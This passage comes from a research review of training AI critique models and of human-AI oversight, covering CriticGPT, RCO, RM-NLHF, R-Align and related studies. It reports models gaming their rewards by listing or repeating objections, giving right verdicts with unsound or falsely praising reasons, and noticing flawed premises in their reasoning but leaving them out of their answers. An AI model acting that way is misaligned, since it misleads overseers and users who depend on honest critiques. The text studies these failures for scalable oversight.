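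None of this shows that labellers reached better verdicts. A critic that made plausible objections to every summary would also raise the share of summaries that drew criticism and lower the ratings. Saunders and colleagues describe a more direct test in an appendix. They asked labellers to choose the better of two answers, then checked their choices against the combined judgement of five unaided labellers. Critiques written by people made individual labellers significantly more accurate. The model's critiques improved accuracy slightly, but this could have been due to chance. The researchers abandoned this design because it needed too much labelling.

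Across five models of increasing capability, labellers found the larger models' critiques of their own answers helpful more often, even though those models' answers were harder to fault. Labellers found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' answers and over 30% of the best models'. But in the experiment on finding flaws with help, labellers had critiques from only the most capable model, so nobody measured how many flaws they would have found with a smaller critic. Even the best model's critiques were helpful less often than critiques written by people.

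### Detecting a flaw without being able to explain it

A critic can only help a reader find flaws that it can describe. Saunders and colleagues used the same model to estimate the probability that an answer was flawed and to write critiques, so they could compare its ability to detect flaws with its ability to describe them.

They drew two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One was to take the answer to which the model gave the lower probability of a flaw. The other was to have the model criticise both answers, ask a person how valid and severe each critique was, and take the answer with the less serious criticism. They then compared each choice with an answer drawn at random from the two, counting a tie as half a win. Half the time the random draw is the chosen answer itself, so even a perfect method wins only

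$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 75\%$$

of comparisons, while choosing blindly wins 50%. If the probabilities won 60% and the critiques 56%, the gap between detecting and explaining would be 4 points.

The gap was positive on the summaries and about the same at every model size. Critiques were more useful for choosing answers when people saw eight per answer instead of one, but they still seemed less useful than the probabilities. On the artificial tasks, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and reading comprehension, meaning that choosing by critiques worked better for those two. The comparison slightly favours critiques, because the person or program that checks them throws out the false ones, and nothing similar filters the probabilities.

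Saunders and colleagues conclude that their models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques. But a positive gap does not prove this. The researchers note that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose answers are often poor, and so detect a bad answer without finding any flaw it could describe in a critique.

The gap limits what a model can explain about its own errors. When it can give only a probability, the reader has to trust the verdict without an explanation. The gap also makes it risky to train a model on the judgements of people who depend on critiques, because flaws that no critique mentions aren't penalised, and the model may drift towards answers that have them.

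Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can look for flaws in a prompt that are identified in the reasoning but not mentioned in the answer. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a maths problem with contradictory quantities of yarn. DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction in its reasoning, but chose one reading and did not mention it in its answer. *RPCBench* (2026) measured how often this happens when people ask for recommendations based on a false premise. Across seven models, the final answer left out the faulty premise in 27% of cases where the reasoning had identified it.

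Those flaws were in the user's request. When the errors are their own, models seem to fail earlier, at detecting them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models could recover from mistakes that researchers inserted into their reasoning, but when the models made the mistakes themselves, the final answer was right in at most 1.9% of cases. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) similarly found that some of the best critics of audio reasoning were worse at critiquing their own reasoning than other models' reasoning. These results are a reason to have a different model review an answer, as in FeedbackQA.

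### CriticGPT and the inserted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to computer code and used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that quoted parts of a program and commented on what was wrong with each.

It is hard to reward good critiques when nobody is sure what is wrong with the code, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then compared their own description with three critiques written by models, rating each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it covered all serious problems, whether it contained invented problems or trivial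 complaints, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to score well on it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests, probably because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code alone. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

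The models also invented many more problems than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but still often. Longer critiques caught more bugs and contained more false alarms, and the researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, and another scores 1.6 and criticises four. If we add $\lambda$ to the score for each criticised passage, the first critique ranks higher when $\lambda = 0.1$ (2.2 to 2.0), but the second ranks higher when $\lambda = 0.3$ (2.8 to 2.6). McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help people most.

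In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their final critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques by people working alone, and about as many as CriticGPT's. The final critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those by people working alone.

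Every program in these tests had a known bug, so the results can't show how often a critic would persuade someone to reject working code. Discrimination can't be calculated without that figure. The researchers also looked at answers of all kinds that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT objected to such an answer, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a serious problem. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This difference may overstate how much the critiques helped, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had singled out, and the critiques may have led some raters to give undeservedly low marks. About three quarters of the objections did not lead to a much lower rating.

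### A larger collection of human critiques

For open-ended requests, such as for advice or an essay, there is usually no single bug to insert. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, instead collected ordinary critiques for the chip company NVIDIA, with more than 7,000 participants in over 80 countries. Those who judged answers about science or code needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience in software engineering. Participants could look up facts online but could not use language models. Three to five people criticised each answer in 50 to 250 words, and the researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most. If even these disagreed strongly, the researchers dropped the answer, whereas Li and colleagues had trained their model to predict such disagreements. The published data include critiques of 81,642 answers and rewritten versions of 14,461.

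Each critique had to begin by stating how helpful the answer was, on a scale from "not" to "perfectly". A model that imitates these critiques will therefore state its verdict first, which builds verdict leakage into its explanations.

The researchers trained one model to write critiques and another to edit answers based on them. When trained only by imitation, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, and reinforcement learning fixed this. On Arena Hard, an automated test with difficult requests, the two models together raised a strong chatbot's score from 85.0 to 87.0. Generating many drafts and critiques and keeping the best result raised it to 92.7.

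The critiques themselves made a modest difference. An editing model trained without them scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, and the equivalent model with them scored 86.4, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the model without critiques did better, at 67.4 against 64.4. This may be partly because many of the critiques only described the answer. The researchers estimate that about two of the ten critiques written for each answer contained constructive criticism.

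People compared 44 pairs of answers from the full system and the original chatbot. They preferred the full system's answer in 16 pairs and the original's in 7, and rated the other 21 about the same. If there were no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The judges were comparing finished answers, so the result doesn't show whether the critiques would have helped them find errors.

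### Rewarding a critique for a better revision

If a critique is meant to improve an answer, developers can test it by having a model revise the answer and checking the result. Nobody then has to write or rate critiques. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version of this idea RCO. The model that wrote the original answer reads the critique and writes $M$ revisions, and a judge model compares each with the original. The reward for critique $c$ is

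$$\text{utility}(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the judge prefers revision $j$, 0.5 if it finds the two equally good and 0 if it prefers the original. Yu and colleagues used five revisions and had the judge compare each pair in both orders.

In this invented example, the question is how much 12 pens cost at £2 for three, and the model has answered £24 instead of £8. Three critiques lead to the following revisions.

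| Critique | Right revisions | Equally wrong revisions | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "£2 buys three pens, not one." | 4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| "Check the arithmetic." | 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| "The answer should be £8." | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Training would favour the third critique, which gives no reason, over the first, which would let a reader see the mistake. Even "Check the arithmetic" gets much of the reward, because the model can redo the sum, but that critique is little use to a reader who can't.

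Now suppose the original answer was £8. One critique marks it as correct, and another marks it as wrong because each pen costs £2. If the model repeats £8 every time despite the false objection, all the revisions tie with the original. Both critiques then get a reward of 0.5, even though a reader who trusted the second would have rejected a right answer.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed this weakness when they trained critics on maths problems. They tried three rewards based on whether the answer was right before and after revision.

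| Original → revised answer | Final correctness | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards made critics too cautious, so they left right answers alone but also left many wrong ones uncorrected. This similarity is unsurprising because, for any given original answer, the two rewards differ only by a constant and so rank its critiques identically. The third reward made critics too aggressive, so they corrected more wrong answers but kept turning right ones into wrong ones. Each reward improved the critic's verdicts on one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worsened them on the other.

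Xi and colleagues first trained the critic on its verdicts alone, with a reward of 1 whenever it correctly called an answer right or wrong. They then added a reward for a correct revision and kept a smaller reward for the verdict. On a set of competition maths problems, a small model answered 36.9% correctly without a critic, 44.2% after revision with a critic trained by imitation, and 48.6% after revision with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's verdicts were 82.8% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the critic trained by imitation and at most 69.3% for two earlier methods that rewarded only revisions. Better verdicts should matter to human readers too, but the experiment measured only the models' performance.

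Yu and colleagues asked people to compare critiques and the revisions that resulted from them. Each figure below is the percentage of 200 cases in which people preferred RCO's output minus the percentage in which they preferred the other critic's.

| RCO compared with | Critiques | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before RCO training | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| The same model trained on preferred critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |
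| A larger model without RCO training | +50.5 | +19.5 |

RCO's advantage in revisions was about 20 points against every rival, regardless of how much people liked the rival's critiques. People liked the critiques from the second critic, which was trained on a model's preferences between critiques, almost as much as RCO's, but those critiques led to clearly worse revisions. How much people like a critique is therefore only a partial guide to whether it improves the answer. The study did not test whether critiques help people judge the original answer.

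Some methods address parts of the problem. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) warns that a successful revision can follow a vague or irrelevant critique, and adds a check that the critique itself is relevant and useful. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) samples several revisions because a single revision is a noisy measure of the critique's quality. *ReCrit* (2026) bases its reward on the change between the first answer and the revised one, and *ProCrit* (2026) gives credit for feedback only if the revision visibly improves the answer.

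That last rule suits a model that revises, but it can overlook critiques that would help a reader. If a health agency has published nothing on a question, the most useful critique of a retrieved passage is that neither it nor any other passage answers the question. This critique couldn't lead to a revision, so it would get no credit. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a valid critique as a claim with evidence, such as a counterexample or a failed test, that a checker can confirm with limited effort. This definition is closer to what readers need, since a critique can meet it whether or not anyone can repair the answer.

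### People working with critics in 2025 and 2026

Code review is where people now use trained critics most visibly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a successor to CriticGPT that can search a whole project and run its code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. The researchers consider a comment worth making only if

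$$P(\text{correct})\times \text{saving} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect})\times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

is positive. Say that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would cost an hour is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a flaw that would cost only 10 minutes, the chance must exceed 75%.

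This is why Trębacz and colleagues argue that critics used in training should be designed differently from those used by people. In training, false alarms do little harm, and missed bugs matter more. People stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong, so the researchers accepted more missed bugs to reduce false alarms. At OpenAI, engineers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, although engineers may also act on mistaken ones, and there was no comparison group without the reviewer.

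Other recent studies tested complete tools, so it is hard to tell how much training on critiques contributed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court filings in debt cases against legal requirements. They were faster and more accurate with an assistant that cited the documents, and made 62% fewer errors on one requirement. But in *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found no overall advantage from simple forms of help in two experiments.

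*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey at a large AI conference in which respondents preferred AI reviews of papers to human ones on six of nine criteria. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and dwell on minor issues, and 49% said the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. AI reviewers may be particularly weak at noticing when a paper leaves something out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were cases in which Litvak had deleted information. The test did not count false alarms.

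False alarms matter less when people recognise them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. The experts rejected 44% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones. However, they seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the judge's output, revising 21% of them when it was wrong and 17% when it was right.

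## Can a model learn the reasons from correctness labels alone?

A model can learn the reasons only in part from correctness labels alone. Label-only training, which rewards a model for the right verdict and ignores its reasons, makes verdicts more accurate. But the reasons often don't improve, and in several experiments from 2026 they got worse. Models gave better reasons when researchers also rewarded them for making the same points as human critics, and their verdicts usually improved a little too. All of this evidence comes from generative reward models that compare two answers, and language models did nearly all the scoring of reasons.

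### Why a guess can earn the full reward

A model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time. Training on correctness labels alone then makes everything in a lucky attempt more probable, including the reasons the model wrote before its guess. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics. The answer to a maths problem could be any number, so a solution that reaches the right one probably used sound steps.

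Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose half of a model's attempts rest on sound reasons, and 90% of these reach the right verdict. The other half rest on unsound reasons and reach it with probability $g$. The share of rewarded attempts that have unsound reasons is then

$$\frac{0.5g}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5g}=\frac{g}{0.9+g}.$$

For a choice between two answers, $g$ is 0.5 and the share is 36%. For a maths problem on which bad working leads to the right number one time in a hundred, the share is 1%.

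People who train models on maths problems often remove multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or reword them so that the model has to supply the answer. Neither is possible when the model's task is to give a verdict, because a verdict is by definition a choice between two options. The same is true when a model judges a single answer as right or wrong, even if that answer is a maths solution.

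Training on labels alone should still gradually favour sound reasons, because in the example attempts with sound reasons earn the reward 90% of the time and guesses earn it 50% of the time. But a model can do better than blind guessing without sound reasons. If people tend to prefer the longer or tidier answer, a model that uses only length and layout might be right 75% of the time, and careful checking would then improve its accuracy by only 15 percentage points.

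In practice, a model with better reasons can have an even smaller edge in accuracy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's collection of human critiques. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode chose the answer that people preferred in 76.0% of comparisons, and RRM-32B, a 2025 reward model trained on labels, did so in 74.7%. A reward based on verdicts would therefore be nearly the same for both. But when the verdict was right, GPT-5's reasons missed the decisive point of a reference judgement 11.7% of the time, while RRM-32B's missed it 59.0% of the time.

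### How often right verdicts came with flawed critiques

Wang and colleagues measured the problem in two settings. On a standard set of 500 maths problems, models hardly ever reached the right answer by invalid steps. On HelpSteer3, where the models compared two answers, right verdicts came with flawed critiques in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7B reward model (about seven billion adjustable numbers). Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring, including for its own output.

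"Flawed" here means too unlike the human critique. The scoring model picks out the core arguments in both texts, leaving aside minor complaints, and counts how many match. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{matches}}{\text{human arguments}+\text{model's arguments}}.$$

In training, a critique counts as sound only if this score is above 0.5, and the figures above seem to use the same rule. The rule is harsh on critiques that make more points than the human one. If the human critic found a fatal error, the scoring model is supposed to treat that error as the only human argument. A critique that catches the error and makes two other serious points then scores $2/(1+3)=0.5$ and fails, although a reader might find it more useful than the human one. So some of the 26% are probably good critiques that made additional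 points.

To choose this method, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and checked which automatic scores agreed with their labels. For one score, a model judged the critique directly. For another, it compared the critique's core arguments with those of a human critic.

| Scoring model | Agreed when judging directly | Agreed when comparing with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
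| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 (73%) | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 (49%) | 42 of 49 (86%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 (27%) | 36 of 49 (73%) |

The human critiques clearly gave these models information they lacked. But 49 items is a small sample, and the 95% interval around the 86% for GPT-5 mini, which the researchers used for training because it was cheaper, runs from about 73% to 93%. They also compared seven ways of scoring with each of three models on the same items, which tends to make the best combinations look better than they are. They acknowledge that errors in the score made training less stable.

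### Adding a bonus for the right reasons

Wang and colleagues propose RM-NLHF, which keeps the reward for the right verdict and adds a bonus $\lambda$, of at most 1, if the critique also matches the human one. A wrong verdict gets no reward, however good the critique. For example, suppose a model makes four attempts at the same comparison, with $\lambda=1$ and the pushes calculated as before.

| Attempt | Label-only reward | Push | Reward with bonus | Push |
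|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, matching reasons | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.51 |
| Right verdict, other reasons | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |

Training still makes the lucky attempt more probable, but by much less than the well-reasoned one. The bonus also helps when all four verdicts are right, because it still separates good critiques from poor ones. The model would learn nothing from the labels alone in that case.

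People had written critiques for only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the training data. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the first model's critiques changed. Leaving out the bonus where there was no human critique did not work. In a smaller experiment, giving the bonus on half of the comparisons led to worse verdicts than never giving it. The researchers attributed this to conflicting rewards.

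A 7B model trained with the bonus used 4,436 different verbs and adjectives in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for a model trained on labels alone. It wrote "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Its verdicts improved less than the paper suggests. The researchers report an average accuracy of 64.8% across seven sets of comparisons, but the seven scores in their table average 63.4%. Training on labels alone raised accuracy from 52.1% to 61.6%, so the bonus added about two points.

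Models could also earn the bonus without reasoning better. The researchers first scored critiques by the share of human arguments they covered, and the model learned to list many objections, which made it more likely that some would match. After they switched to the $F_1$ score, which penalises extra arguments, the model eventually began to repeat the same point. Its critiques became very long, its bonus rose and its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the scoring model to give zero to any critique that repeats itself. Rewarding a match with human reasons is better than ignoring those reasons, but a model can still earn the reward with unhelpful critiques.

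### What label-only training did to the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tracked the models' reasons before and after training. They call right verdicts for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term researchers usually keep for a model that hides its aims from its trainers. In these experiments, the models learned to reach the same verdict as people without finding the faults people had found, which does not involve hiding anything.

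The researchers first used GPT-5 to turn each set of human critiques into a checklist. The model split the critiques into separate reasons, merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks such as "Response 2 is better". The researchers kept 1,000 comparisons with three to seven reasons each, divided equally among code, general requests, science and questions in various languages. On average, each comparison had 4.37 human reasons. The researchers themselves read 93 of the checklists and found them faithful to the original critiques.

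The model under test then listed its five most important reasons and gave a verdict. Another language model compared each of these reasons with each human one, scoring every pair from 0 (absent, contradictory or too vague) to 1 (the same point with the same evidence). Each reason could count towards only one match, so that a single sweeping remark couldn't cover several human points. Rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that the model recovers, averaged over all $N$ comparisons:

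$$RC=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|},$$

where $S_k$ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives for comparison $k$, and $|H_k|$ is the number of human reasons.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called "Tips", on the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. Human critics preferred answer B to answer A. They noted that A never named the product, used hashtags and went over the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B, but o3's reasons matched three of the four human ones and o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for promising advertisements "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, but didn't check whether A kept to the limit.

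The researchers then trained two copies of the same model on HelpSteer3, one with labels alone and the other with both labels and critique supervision. They also tested both on 207 comparisons of creative writing, with critiques written by a different group of people.

| Share of human reasons recovered | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| After label-only training | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
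| After critique supervision | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

HelpSteer3 comparisons have an average of 4.37 human reasons each. The model recovered roughly 1.1 of these before training, 0.9 after label-only training and 1.6 after critique supervision. The two trained copies earned almost the same reward for their verdicts during training, so a developer watching only that reward would not have seen the difference.

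On creative writing, critique supervision mostly prevented a loss and added only 0.014 to the starting score. Skill at finding what people object to may not carry over well from one kind of text to another. The checklists also differ. For HelpSteer3, GPT-5 had instructions to keep only faults, whereas the published creative-writing examples include praise, such as a remark that an article has a logical structure. A model trained to list faults would miss those points.

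It is hard to say how good a score of 0.3718 is. Even the best of 19 leading models recovered only about 0.4 of the human reasons. But each checklist pools the objections of several critics, and the researchers did not measure how many of those objections another person would have found. The matching seems stable, since two different language models gave nearly identical scores, but this does not show that people would agree with them.

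#### One-sided praise

Label-only training changed the kind of reasons the model gave as well as the number of matches. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, checked each reason for seven flaws. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.76% of reasons before training to 61.97% after label-only training. With critique supervision instead, it made up 0.05%. Reasons about style alone and claims that nobody could check also became more common after label-only training. The researchers suggest that the model often picks an answer first and then praises it.

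The praise was sometimes false. For example, one user asked how to stop a program that converts old Python code from adding certain lines. Both answers recommended command-line options that, according to the human critics, were wrong or did not exist. The model trained on labels praised answer A for using the "actual" option. The model with critique supervision pointed out that neither option worked as described.

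For a reader, that first critique would be worse than none, because it gives a specific and confident reason to accept a wrong answer. But nobody in any of the four studies used a critique to decide whether to accept an answer, so the effect on discrimination is unknown. The near disappearance of one-sided praise could even make critiques less useful. A reader with a right answer needs to know why it is right, and the good critiques in FeedbackQA often summarised the useful part of an answer. A reward based on a list of faults does little to teach a model to explain what is right about an answer.

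#### Why the verdict must stay in the reward

The reward in this experiment depends on the order of the reasons, to encourage the model to put the important ones first. For each reason that matches a human one, it takes the share of reasons up to that point in the list that match, and it divides the sum of these shares by the number of human reasons. If there are four human reasons and the model's first and third match, the reward is

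$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}\right)=0.42.$$

If the third and fourth match instead, it is $\tfrac{1}{4}(\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{4})=0.21$. The researchers multiply this by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong, so a good list with the wrong verdict scores 0, as does a lucky guess with irrelevant reasons.

They also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because nothing in the reward connected the two. A reader who skipped to the verdict would have got little benefit from the model, even if its critique was sound.

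Keeping both parts also made the verdicts more accurate. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which largely test objective correctness, a 14B model averaged 76.8% accuracy with labels alone and 82.9% with critique supervision. A 30B model averaged 80.3% and 84.6%.

### The damage varies between models

Lai and colleagues used a simpler reward. A judge model reads a reference judgement, identifies the decisive reasons in it and checks whether the critique includes them. The reward is 1 if the critique includes those reasons and the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often right verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with reasons that failed this check.

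| Right verdicts with the wrong reasons, % | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| After label-only training | 44.6 | 46.9 |
| After R-Align training | 34.6 | 29.2 |

Label-only training made the 14B model's reasons clearly worse while raising its verdict accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%. It changed almost nothing for the 8B model. On two other sets of comparisons, the 14B model lost about nine points on each, and the 8B model lost about one or two. Label-only training therefore doesn't always spoil a model's reasons. The 14B model may have lost more because its reasons were better to begin with.

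A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, produced the reference judgements. For HelpSteer3, it merged several people's critiques into one. Most of the other training data had only labels, so Gemini was given the label and wrote a justification for it. Gemini also did the final scoring, which makes its own error rate of 5.6% hard to trust. People assessed 53 of the 14B model's critiques against the references, and Gemini's assessments agreed well with theirs ($F_1$ of 0.90). This supports Gemini's comparison of critiques with references, but those people were not asked whether the references were right.

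The quality of the reasons also seemed to matter when the reward models were used to train other models. Lai and colleagues used each one to judge a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, then tested the chatbot on mathematics, science, code and general requests. The chatbot scored 57.6% on average with the label-trained 8B judge and 59.7% with the R-Align version. With the 14B judges, it scored 59.4% and 61.7%. With the untrained 8B model as judge, it scored 58.1%, slightly higher than with the label-trained one.

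Lai and colleagues report that the chatbot's score correlated at 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 comparisons on which its judge got both the verdict and the reasons right, but at only 0.37 with the judge's verdict accuracy. The gap is much smaller for the six judges whose results the paper lists in full, where the same calculation gives correlations of 0.90 and 0.81. The lower correlation for verdict accuracy is probably due largely to RRM-32B, whose verdicts were about as accurate as the others' but which caused the chatbot's performance to collapse. This one case is a good reason to examine a judge's reasoning, but it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

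### Making 12,000 critiques go further

Human critiques are expensive, and most collections of preferences have none. In October 2026, the *EnGRICH* researchers, Li and colleagues, tried to spread 12,000 human critiques over 60,000 comparisons, of which the other 48,000 had only labels. They used the critiques to train a helper model that reads a question and two answers and lists up to five points that a good critique should make. Another helper then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique under review. The resulting score, Keypoint-F1, is

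$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

for $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points. A critique with three points matched, one missing and one wrong scores $6/(6+1+2)=6/9$, or 0.67. If it had left out the wrong point instead of misstating it, the score would be $6/8$, or 0.75. A false claim therefore costs more than an omission, which seems right for a reader who might believe it.

The reward for a right verdict is 1 plus half of this score, or 1.33 in the example. The helpers are also used when all eight attempts at a comparison reach the wrong verdict. Every reward is then zero, so the model would normally learn nothing. The researchers pick one failed critique and have the model revise it using the list of missing and incorrect points, without telling it which answer is better or that its verdict was wrong. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed attempt.

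To extend the lists to the 48,000 comparisons without critiques, the researchers also trained the first helper on correctness labels. It received a higher reward when critiques that reached the right verdict scored higher on its points than critiques that reached the wrong one. Correctness labels can help to choose between lists of possible faults, even though they don't show which faults an answer has.

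The methods differ most in how they treat a lucky guess. All of them give nothing for a wrong verdict.

| Method | Right verdict, no matching reasons | Right verdict, all reasons match | Source of the reference reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 1 | 1 | None |
| RM-NLHF | 1 | 1 + λ | People; a second model predicts the bonus elsewhere |
| Rationale consistency | 0 | 1 | People |
| R-Align | 0 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro, partly from human critiques |
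| EnGRICH | 1 | 1.5 | A helper model trained on human critiques |

EnGRICH also compares most of these methods on the same two starting models, which is fairer than comparing results across the separate papers. The figures are average verdict accuracy across seven tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
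| Rationale consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The two earlier forms of critique supervision produced verdicts no more accurate than those from training on labels alone. This casts real doubt on the larger gains reported in the original papers, although the comparison was not quite even. The rationale-consistency method needs human critiques, so it could train on only the 12,000 comparisons that included them. It nearly matched label-only training with a fifth of the data.

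Only part of EnGRICH's lead comes from rewarding better critiques. When the researchers removed that reward but kept the guided revisions, the larger model still averaged 68.2%. The change hurt its critiques more than its verdicts, and the share of right verdicts with poor critiques rose from 17.14% to 25.81%. Critique supervision on the 12,000 comparisons alone gave an average of 67.4%, the same as label-only training. Even the full method's critiques had limited overlap with the human ones, averaging an $F_1$ of 0.19 on comparisons that every version of the model got right.

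### Other systems' answers

In all four papers, the models judged answers that they had not just written. Their critiques are explanations of correctness, like those of the FeedbackQA reranker. Better critiques don't imply that a model can faithfully explain its own answer, or even that it can find its own mistakes, which seems to be harder than finding another system's.

The models also had two answers to compare, whereas a person using a question-answering system usually has one. Having both makes some faults easier to see, such as an omission when only one answer mentions the product. A model trained on comparisons might therefore be worse at noticing what is missing from a single answer. But the basic weakness of label-only training should still apply to single answers, because "right" and "wrong" are also just two options.

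### Do people have to write the reasons?

The case for relying on labels is that they are cheap and models learn a good deal from them. The 7B model in the RM-NLHF experiment got most of its improvement from labels, and Xi and colleagues also began training their maths critic with rewards for verdicts alone. Better verdicts can also bring better reasons. On one set of comparisons in the R-Align experiments, label-only training raised the share on which the 8B model got both the verdict and the reasons right from 62.4% to 66.1%, simply because it got many more verdicts right. For the 14B model, that share fell from 70.2% to 62.5%.

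The problem also seems to shrink as models become more capable. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, a 4B model had the wrong reasons for 44.8% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 34.9% for a version that reasons at length before answering. For the strongest models of 2025, the figure was mostly between about 6% and 25%. A developer who starts from a strong model may therefore gain less from critiques, but label-only training could still remove some of the model's good habits, as it did with the 14B model.

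Even if labels are not enough, the reasons might not have to come from people. RM-NLHF remarks that human critiques "may not be necessary", but adds that this needs more research. R-Align is some evidence for this view, since it improved critiques using references that Gemini had mostly written from labels. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* argues instead that models which recover only about 40% of human reasons are not yet reliable substitutes for human critics.

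These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different tests. R-Align requires a critique to name the decisive reason, and strong models usually do. Rationale consistency gives full marks only for finding every fault on a list that several people compiled. A strong model may well find the main fault and miss most of the rest, and for many readers the main fault is enough to reject an answer. Human critiques would then matter most where models make the same mistakes, because a reference written by a model can't correct a mistake that the model itself makes.

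## How reliable are users' judgements as training material?

Chatbot users often react to the answers, but about half of their complaints concern only what the individual user wanted, and they sometimes praise answers that developers try to prevent. Complaints still help a model fix an answer, especially if the user explains how. Judgements from people who can't properly check an answer are riskier, because training on them can reward answers that merely sound right.

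### What users write after an answer

FeedbackQA's workers were paid to judge answers, but ordinary users often judge them in passing, in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such feedback in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations.

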